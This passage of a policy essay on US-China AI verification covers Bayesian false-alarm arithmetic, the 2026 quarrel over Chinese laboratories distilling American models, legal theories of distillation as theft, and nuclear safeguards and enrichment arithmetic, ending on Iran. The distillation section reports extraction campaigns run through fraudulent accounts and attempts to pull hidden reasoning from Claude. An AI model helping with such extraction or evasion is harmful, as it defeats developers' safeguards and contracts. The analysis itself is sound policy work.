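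Deployment, the last stage, covers the rules and institutions around a system. Military and civilian AI are easier to separate if the army runs its own specialised versions than if every improvement to a commercial product passes straight to soldiers. Companies could help outsiders tell the two apart by publishing rules on which customers they will serve, and for what purposes. But such rules depend on candour, and armed forces tend to test their systems in secret.

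On Hickey's account, outsiders can classify AI best once it is attached to something they can see, but by then there is less time to respond. Governments that want an earlier warning have to act on weaker evidence and will make more mistakes.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose the two countries agree to forbid a certain kind of AI work, such as designing pathogens. There are 10,000 AI projects, and 10 of them break the rule. The governments have a test that flags 90% of forbidden projects and 1% of innocent ones, which is far more accurate than any test they are likely to have in practice.

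Suppose 10 of 10,000 projects are forbidden, and a test flags 9 of those 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 innocent projects, or about 100. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flagged projects, about 8%, are forbidden. The test is accurate, but innocent projects are so common that even a small error rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags. If 1,000 of the 10,000 projects were forbidden, about 91% of the projects the test flagged would be forbidden.

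Let M be the harm done by a forbidden project that goes unpunished, and F the harm of punishing an innocent one. Punishing all 109 on the list prevents 9M and causes 100F, so it makes sense only if M is more than about 11 times F.

The two governments will disagree about that ratio even if both are honest. If Washington is judging Chinese projects, a miss could leave Americans facing a dangerous weapon with no warning, while a false alarm mainly hurts a Chinese company, which loses its suppliers or foreign customers. An American official might put M at 50 times F and a Chinese official at twice F. Both could accept all the figures in the example and still recommend opposite policies. The positions reverse when Beijing is the accuser, as it was over the supposed backdoor in Claude.

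In Coe and Vaynman's model, the watcher may miss cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. Their main historical case, Iraq, includes both errors. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq came very close to a nuclear weapon, and the United States didn't know how close. Iraq then gave up its programmes by 1996, but it kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and away from the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons work and also guarded Saddam Hussein. He had reason to worry, because the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

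American officials took his refusal as a sign of guilt. Analysts had missed weapons programmes that Iraq hid earlier, so the lack of direct evidence didn't reassure them, and a false alarm became more likely. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no active weapons programmes. The invasion and the fighting that followed killed more than 100,000 Iraqis and about 4,500 American troops.

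A false alarm also harms the accuser. The accused may retaliate, and other governments are slower to believe the next accusation, even a correct one. American warnings about weapons programmes met more scepticism for years after 2003. A government that considers these harms will set F higher than one that considers only the harm to the company it is punishing.

Treating a flag as a reason to look more closely, rather than as proof, would also do less harm. If a second test is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 guilty projects and only 1 of the 100 innocent ones. About eight in nine accusations would then be correct, though 2 of the original 10 forbidden projects would have escaped. Independence is hard to achieve, since two agencies that study the same satellite pictures will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second test is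 a visit by inspectors, about 100 innocent companies would have to open their laboratories to a rival to confirm 8 guilty ones.

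## Is distillation a routine practice or a form of theft?

The false alarms in that example were mistakes about a rule that both governments had accepted. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on a rule about distillation, so they could study the same records of a Chinese company's conduct and still disagree about whether it had done anything wrong.

### How a student model learns from a teacher

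In a 2015 paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean explained how a small network, the student, can learn from a large one, the teacher. A network that classifies pictures gives every possible label a probability, and Hinton and his colleagues realised that the probabilities of the wrong labels are useful too. Given a photograph of a husky, the teacher may be confident that the answer is "dog", but it will rate "wolf" as far more likely than "car". A student trained on these probabilities learns that a husky looks more like a wolf than a car, which it couldn't learn from the label "dog" alone.

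A confident network gives the wrong labels such tiny probabilities that they have almost no effect on a student. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them by dividing every score by a number T, the temperature, before converting the scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

zᵢ is the score for label i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the labels. Suppose the scores for dog, wolf and car are 5, 3 and −2. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.1%. At T = 4 they are about 56%, 34% and 10%, which gives the student a much clearer indication of how the three labels relate.

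The student trains at the same temperature until its probabilities resemble the teacher's, usually while also learning the correct labels. Softening shrinks the teacher's corrections to the student by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied that part of the training signal by T² to compensate. In one experiment they removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. After they adjusted one setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in a test, because the teacher's probabilities had shown which other digits looked a little like a 3.

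A company that rents a frontier model can't do this, because the seller doesn't share all the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models at the American research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that people now use "distillation" more loosely to mean training on a stronger model's written answers. Some developers also collect the stronger model's written reasoning, where they can get it, or have it grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. Lambert would rather call all this synthetic data.

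The looser meaning of distillation has no clear boundary. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to write some examples and trains a small specialised model on them to turn PDF files into clean text. The small model then cleans a huge number of documents, and the developer trains an entirely new model on the result. Lambert asks whether that last model is distilled from GPT, a question that a law against distillation would have to settle.

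### Who distils openly

Frontier companies distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Anthropic's Sonnet, the mid-sized version of Claude, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to distillation from internal versions of Opus. Ai2 trained Olmo partly on the outputs of other developers' models, both open and closed. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court in 2026 whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another, then answered "Partly" when pressed for a yes or no.

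Chinese researchers have been open about distillation too. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen. In 2025 Alibaba researchers published a paper on using GPT-4 to write training material in other languages. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to put small, cheap models into factories, although the documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

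### The quarrel of 2026

OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of copying since early 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. Detailed accusations began with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell in China.

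| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and safe replies to politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that the company redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also said it had high confidence about who was behind each campaign. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust from a competitor, though OpenAI and Google complained of similar campaigns the same month.

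Republican congressmen Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April. The bill would require the government to publish a list of foreign "model extraction" attackers and allow the president to freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 a week later, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*.

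Kratsios issued the White House memorandum that provoked Xu's commentary the day after the vote. In it, the White House promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practice and "explore a range of measures" to hold the culprits accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, found this underwhelming and noted that the memorandum, issued just before President Trump was due to visit Xi, omitted chip controls. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter abroad. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

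In June Anthropic wrote to two senators, accusing operators linked to Alibaba of extracting Claude's responses. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* puts the alleged total at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That six-week total is far more than Anthropic had attributed to all three laboratories in February.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five days later Bessent threatened sanctions and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. He may have meant the tendency of some Chinese models to identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. Kratsios then said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot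 credited design changes for Kimi K3's progress and denied that distillation was responsible.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and arguing that Chinese models had followed the American ones too quickly for copying to explain them. Chinese officials were more flexible in private. The Straits Times reports that at talks in Chengdu that month, American officials warned that some collection of outputs could amount to theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice but said it was open to acting where the conduct did constitute theft of intellectual property. It made no concrete commitments.

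On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies by name. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies say the companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. This is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them. The agencies also recognised distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

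China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It called distillation neutral and attacked the American companies' user agreements as unfair, especially the clauses that exclude whole countries. It offered to discuss AI in the dialogue the two presidents had agreed to hold, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

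Washington had imposed no trade restrictions over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Some Chinese developers had asked the ministry that regulates them where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, and they evidently didn't think its answer settled the matter.

### How much a student gains

Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to a US official cited by The Straits Times. Anthropic made the milder claim that rapid Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If either claim is right, stopping distillation would do a lot to restore the American lead.

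Lambert used Anthropic's February figures to estimate what the laboratories could have gained. He assumed that each exchange produced 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which makes 150 to 400 billion tokens in all, mostly for MiniMax. Olmo 3 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of comparable material, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable for a larger project. The total was therefore large enough to improve a model noticeably. However, he expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and suspected that most of the company's researchers didn't know about them.

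The raw amount is a poor guide, though, because a student sometimes gets worse after training on a good teacher's answers. Distilled answers are most useful near the start of post-training, the stage that refines a finished general model for particular tasks. Extensive reinforcement learning follows, in which the student must generate its own attempts, so the developer still has to pay for most of the computing. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concluded in the summer that distillation was becoming less important as reinforcement learning grew. It still helps a laboratory enter a field where it has little experience, such as advanced physics problems. He also thought Fable 5 had come out too late to influence Kimi K3. Kratsios could still be right that Moonshot copied Fable, if Moonshot was collecting material for a later model.

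Lambert's judgement deserves weight because he has built models this way, but he also has an interest in the outcome, since he wants American academics to remain free to distil and opposes any ban on Chinese open-weight models. Later evidence suggests that he may have underrated the effect on particular companies. In November, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better American safeguards against distillation. That claim comes from one anonymous source. New limits on overseas computing also threatened to delay the model further.

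Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA that cutting off distillation quickly affects some laboratories' minor releases, which depend on post-training, while a new flagship model needs a huge initial training run and therefore compute. This fits both accounts and suggests that American safeguards can delay Chinese models by some months but can't keep them permanently behind. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than the big technology companies, which have plenty of their own data.

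Some people on both sides think distillation can also harm the developers who use it. Kratsios argued, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American defences improve. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers warned that relying on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

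### Is it theft in law?

Breaking into a laboratory and copying a model's parameters would be theft by almost anyone's standards, and Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed in 2015 not to support that kind of commercial hacking. Distillers send a model questions and keep its answers without ever obtaining its parameters, so an American prosecutor who wanted to call this theft would have to identify the stolen property. Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the possibilities in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*.

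Copyright protects a model's software code, but distillation doesn't copy the code. The model's answers generally have no human author, so the company that runs it can't claim copyright in them. Patents protect inventions, but a student model can imitate a teacher without using any patented method.

Trade-secret law is more promising for the companies, because they keep their models secret. But it protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to hide, and a chatbot gives its answers to anyone with an account. The companies' best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed against people who had scraped life-insurance quotes from a website. Anyone could get a single quote, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough to rebuild much of a private database. Sokhansanj doubts that the case covers distillation, since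 it also involved claims of copied software code.

He acknowledged that the answer would change if distillers obtained a model's complete hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. This is now the weakest part of his analysis. Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. OpenAI has since said it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning from its models, and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Lambert, who is critical of the theft argument, believes the most useful distillation data includes reasoning that the seller meant to hide. A trade-secret claim limited to hidden reasoning looks much stronger than one that covers every answer.

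Most distillers of closed models break a contract. Anthropic's terms forbid training a competing system without permission, and OpenAI's terms restrict it, with some exceptions. Sokhansanj objects to calling this theft because the word would then cover any breach of any website's terms.

Computer-fraud law fits better. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By that reasoning, a paying customer who secretly trains a model on Claude's answers probably hasn't broken the act either. A customer who returns under a false name after Anthropic has cut them off has a weaker defence. Sokhansanj compares this to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which a federal appeals court upheld convictions for logging in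 to a state website with other people's credentials.

### Punishing fraud or protecting capability

Sokhansanj wants the government to focus on fraudulent access and to let American companies share information about it without breaching antitrust law. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) agrees that distillation itself should stay legal, but also wants Washington to be ready to sanction Chinese laboratories for "industrial-scale fraud". He thinks stopping the abuses would slow Chinese progress but not end it, because the laboratories also do serious research of their own.

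Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that private defences fail because banned accounts soon reappear and the laboratories lose nothing by trying again. It therefore proposes that the American government impose increasingly heavy penalties in three phases. The government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled American goods without a licence. Next it would cut them off from American cloud computing and freeze the assets of the individuals responsible. As a last resort it would freeze the companies' own assets. Each phase would come with conditions for lifting it, such as a verifiable promise to stop.

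This plan avoids the question of what property the laboratories have taken. The government can list a company if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company is acting against American security interests. Just Security argues that the Chinese military could gain from any capability that Chinese companies extract, whether or not an American company legally owns it.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research group, also wants the government to consider using the Entity List, but it does call the conduct theft. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends assessing whether a 2022 law on stolen trade secrets applies. The law requires the president to impose at least five of twelve sanctions on anyone who knowingly takes part in, or benefits from, significant theft. IAPS admits that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a "novel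 interpretation". It also admits that researchers disagree about how much distillation achieves, but recommends acting as a precaution.

Precaution is easier to defend for the first phase of Just Security's plan than for the last. An Entity List entry can be reversed, and it would deny the laboratories chips that they mostly can't buy openly anyway. Freezing the assets of China's leading AI companies could provoke Beijing into restricting exports of critical minerals, as Just Security acknowledges, and that is a large risk to take over a gain that nobody has measured.

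### Five places to draw the line

Two governments that wanted a shared rule on distillation could base it on the technique itself, breach of contract, deceptive access, the scale of collection, or the danger of the capability the student model acquires.

A rule based on the technique alone would be simple, but it would condemn either everyone who uses distillation or no one. The Chinese ministry prefers to condemn no one. Fedasiuk points out that a complete ban would be unenforceable, since any customer with access to a model's answers can turn them into training data. A ban would also protect two or three frontier companies from competition by every smaller developer.

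If the line is drawn at the contract, engineers can read it before they start work. The House bill, as introduced, takes this approach among others. It counts as an attack any unauthorised extraction that breaks terms against training other models, even if the customer gave a real name and paid for access. A private company could therefore create a sanctionable offence by editing the terms on its website. The bill also applies only to foreigners, so a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers could be listed as an attacker, while xAI could not. The Center for Data Innovation, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), supports new legislation because it considers existing law too weak against coordinated extraction, but it wants changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research.

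A court could apply a rule against deceptive access without deciding what distillation is, because it would only have to ask whether somebody lied to get in or returned under another name after the seller had closed the account. Lambert draws the line in nearly the same place when he suggests calling the abuse jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into revealing what its developer meant to withhold. But Anthropic refuses all customers in China, so a Chinese engineer who wants Claude to fix a spreadsheet has to hide being in China, just as one who wants to copy Claude does. A rule against deception alone would therefore also catch people who have no interest in distillation. The rule would have to require both deception and an intention to train a model, and the seller holds most of the evidence of both.

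A rule based on scale would need a numerical limit, and the complaints so far give little guidance on where to set it. Google complained of a campaign with 100,000 queries and Anthropic of one with 28.8 million. A limit low enough to include DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be hard to justify, since Sokhansanj thinks DeepSeek may have done only what Musk says every AI company does. Heavy use can also be innocent, because developers often use many tokens to clean data they already own. Scale works better as evidence of purpose, or as a reason for a heavier penalty, than as the offence itself.

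Dangerous capability comes closest to what Xu calls genuine risk. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teacher's safeguards, so they could help people build biological weapons or attack computer networks. Just Security reports that researchers have found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. By Anthropic's count, however, DeepSeek took the least from Claude of the three laboratories, so the contracts are better evidence of China's use of commercial AI than of the effects of distillation. A dangerous model is also just as dangerous if its developer never distilled anything. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to find out whether distillation improves hazardous skills, and whether people could get the same help from open-weight models already in circulation.

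Applying the five lines to known cases shows how differently they work. The last two rows rely on Anthropic's account.

| Case | Technique | Breach of contract | Deceptive access | Scale | Danger gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic distils Opus into Sonnet | Forbids it | Allows it | Allows it | Depends on the number | Allows it, since Anthropic already had the capability |
| Ai2 trains Olmo on open models | Forbids it | Usually allows it | Allows it | Depends on the number | Usually allows it, since the teachers are public |
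| xAI trains on OpenAI's outputs | Forbids it | Probably forbids it | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Probably allows it | Unknown |
| MiniMax's 13 million exchanges | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Forbids it | Unknown |

Deceptive access with intent to train is the most workable of these lines. It does not restrict ordinary research, it has some basis in American law, and Chinese officials could accept it without conceding that distillation is wrong. The seriousness of a breach could then depend on its scale. Dangerous capabilities need a separate rule that covers every powerful model, however its developer made it.

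### Double standards

One part of Beijing's complaint of double standards is that American companies built their models from other people's work. They trained on text from across the internet, often without permission, and are still fighting copyright suits over it. Musk, whose company had distilled OpenAI's models, said after Anthropic's February announcement that Anthropic was guilty of stealing training data "at massive scale."

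Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue American companies, while the Chinese laboratories are beyond the courts' reach, and that the American government's security interest doesn't depend on its companies being innocent. The reply is sound, but it changes the accusation. If the real objection is that an adversary's army might benefit, the offence depends on who did the copying, and Beijing can fairly object to the word "theft".

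The other part is that American companies distil Chinese models and build products on them. The ministry is right about the facts. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, reports that Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, trained its Inkling model partly on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The ministry also cites nearly 200 American start-ups that urged their government not to cut off Chinese open-weight models. But Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, so Thinking Machines didn't need a false account to learn from it. A Chinese company that distilled a closed model used the same technique, but it lied to get access.

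The American companies' contracts make the comparison more awkward. Sequoia points out that a Western laboratory may lawfully learn from a Chinese open model, while those contracts prohibit the same use of GPT or Claude. If Kimi learned some of its skills from Claude, an American start-up can legally acquire those skills from Moonshot but not from Anthropic. Washington could answer Beijing better if it also held American companies to a rule against deceptive access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already applies to them.

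## How do nuclear, chemical and biological treaties separate peaceful from forbidden work?

A rule against deceptive distillation would depend partly on how a customer intended to use a model's answers, and customers can lie about that. Arms control negotiators have had the same difficulty since the 1960s. Uranium fuels both power stations and bombs, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War is now a raw material for plastics, and vaccine researchers have to grow the germ they want to protect people against. Three treaties permit the peaceful work and forbid the weapons, but each uses a different mixture of purpose tests, lists and thresholds.

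### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, let five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had exploded one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promised not to acquire them.

That promise is in Article II of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. These countries undertake not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". The last four words closed a loophole for peaceful explosives. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, but the same devices could destroy a city, so the negotiators banned them whatever their purpose. Under Article V, the nuclear powers agreed to offer the others any benefits of peaceful explosions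 at a low price that excluded the cost of research.

Purpose does matter for everything short of an explosive. Article IV guarantees every member an "inalienable right" to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. This is close to what Beijing asks for in AI, including the duty to share. Article IV doesn't list permitted activities, so a member may enrich uranium or separate plutonium if it has a peaceful reason. It may also build a reactor for a submarine, because the treaty bans explosives, not all military uses. The Article IV right depends on complying with Articles I and II, and in 1995 the members agreed that it also depends on Article III.

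Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that they aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to explosives. These checks, known as safeguards, cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities. Exporters may not supply such material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, unless safeguards will apply. The agency must also avoid hampering a country's economic development. Members can therefore do nearly any peaceful work with uranium if they let the agency account for the material.

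### Keeping count

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs need, and enrichment raises that share. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium in units called significant quantities. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines one unit as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded", including an allowance for losses in manufacturing. The agency also estimates how long a cheat would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb.

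| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make metal parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Either material as an oxide or other pure compound | As above | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material in used reactor fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

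These times are deliberately pessimistic. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says they assume the cheating state has already built the secret workshops, tested the process and made the rest of the weapon. Inspectors try to return often enough to notice a theft before the time runs out. In practice they have aimed to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year. A state with the metal already in store could finish in 10 days, before inspectors came back.

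The quantities are also open to question. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the agency's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The agency is chronically short of money and would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted the lower number, which is partly why the 8 kg figure has lasted.

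### India and Iraq

India never joined the NPT. In May 1974 it exploded a device made with plutonium from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water. Canada and the United States had supplied these on the understanding that India would use them only for peaceful purposes, but only India was in a position to judge whether a use was peaceful. Its government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its word. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

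Supplier countries, including both the United States and the Soviet Union, responded from 1975 by agreeing on a list of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards, and only to buyers who renounced all nuclear explosions. The two rivals could agree because neither gained when a third country acquired nuclear weapons. But the buyers had no say in the list, and many developing countries thought it broke the promise of Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 the group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, exempted India from its main condition at American urging, which made the list look like a tool of foreign policy as well as safety.

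Iraq was a member, and its case was worse. Before 1991 inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in order. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large undeclared enrichment programme, some of it at Tuwaitha itself. The agency had verified that Iraq's declarations were correct, but not that they were complete.

In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts the protocol reports on more of its nuclear industry, including work that involves no nuclear material. It also lets inspectors into undeclared places at short notice, where they can wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. The agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only for countries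 under the protocol. Accepting the protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003, stopped applying it in 2006, applied it again from 2016 and stopped in 2021.

### How much of the work is already done in reactor fuel?

A country that makes its own reactor fuel is much closer to weapons material than the percentages suggest. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, then

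SWU = P·V(xₚ) + W·V(x_w) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

Here xₚ, x_w and x_f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, the waste and the feed. The material has to balance, so F = P + W and F·x_f = P·xₚ + W·x_w. Making a kilogram of weapons-grade (90%) uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste, takes about 193 units.

Suppose the plant does this in two stages, first to the 4.5% typical of power-reactor fuel and then to 90%. Suppose also that the second stage's leftovers are as rich as natural uranium, so they can be reused in the first stage. The first stage then takes about 147 units and the second about 46, so about 76% of the work is done by the time the uranium is ordinary reactor fuel.

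| Enrichment | Typical significance | Share of the work to 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | Limit in the 2015 deal with Iran | 73% |
| 4.5% | Power-reactor fuel | 76% |
| 20% | The agency's line between low and high enrichment | 92% |
| 60% | Iran's highest declared level | 98% |

Enrichment mostly means removing unwanted atoms. Only about one in 140 atoms of natural uranium is uranium-235. In reactor fuel, one in 22 is, so most of the unwanted atoms have already been removed. No percentage marks the point where peaceful enrichment becomes military, and a limit on the enrichment level works only alongside limits on how much uranium a country keeps and how many enrichment machines it runs.

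### Iran

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran replied that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty entitled it to enrich. Western governments answered that a country which had hidden nuclear work from inspectors couldn't rely on that right. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of weapons-related work before the end of 2003. Iran Daily, a government-owned Iranian newspaper, complains that other countries have long been suspicious of peaceful nuclear work by non-nuclear states. Iran's record gave grounds for suspicion, though it didn't settle whether Iran still wanted a bomb.

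The 2015 deal between Iran and six powers, including the United States and China, set numerical limits and avoided the argument about rights. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. That stock would contain about 7 kg of uranium-235, a tenth of the agency's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. For ten years, Iran would enrich with only 5,060 of its older centrifuges. Inspectors could also monitor uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which helped close the gap that Iraq had exploited. American officials estimated that Iran would need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months.

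The deal's numerical limits were clear, and inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to them. President Trump still left the deal in May 2018, arguing among other things that the limits expired too soon. Iran began exceeding them in 2019, and in April 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to an IAEA estimate cited in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). If all of it were enriched to 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Power stations don't use uranium this enriched. But in March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a weapon. The US government also wavered on how much enrichment to allow. In April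 Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, suggested on television that Iran might keep enriching to 3.67%, and the next day said it had to stop altogether.

On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined nine days later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report of November 2026 in which the agency says it still doesn't know the new plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

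A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but no other site. The agency has asked for gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return. On 19 November, four Western governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

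Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. A deputy foreign minister had already said that inspectors wouldn't see the damaged sites until the war ended for good and the United States met Iran's conditions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

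Najafi has a point about who interrupted the inspections, and Iran may fear that telling inspectors where the uranium is would also reveal it to future attackers. That doesn't excuse Iran's failure to tell the agency anything about its declared nuclear sites and material apart from the Bushehr power station. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, says he can no longer confirm that Iran's programme is peaceful. This isn't evidence that Iran has diverted anything, and he sees no sign that Iran has tried to rebuild its damaged plants. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, but it also left the outside world unable to account for the uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would push AI rivals to accept inspection, but in Iran actual attacks have so far had the opposite effect.

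### Chemicals and their purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats any toxic chemical, and any ingredient for making one, as a weapon unless the owner intends it for "purposes not prohibited" and holds it in types and quantities that fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement (including riot control), and military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, such as rocket fuel.

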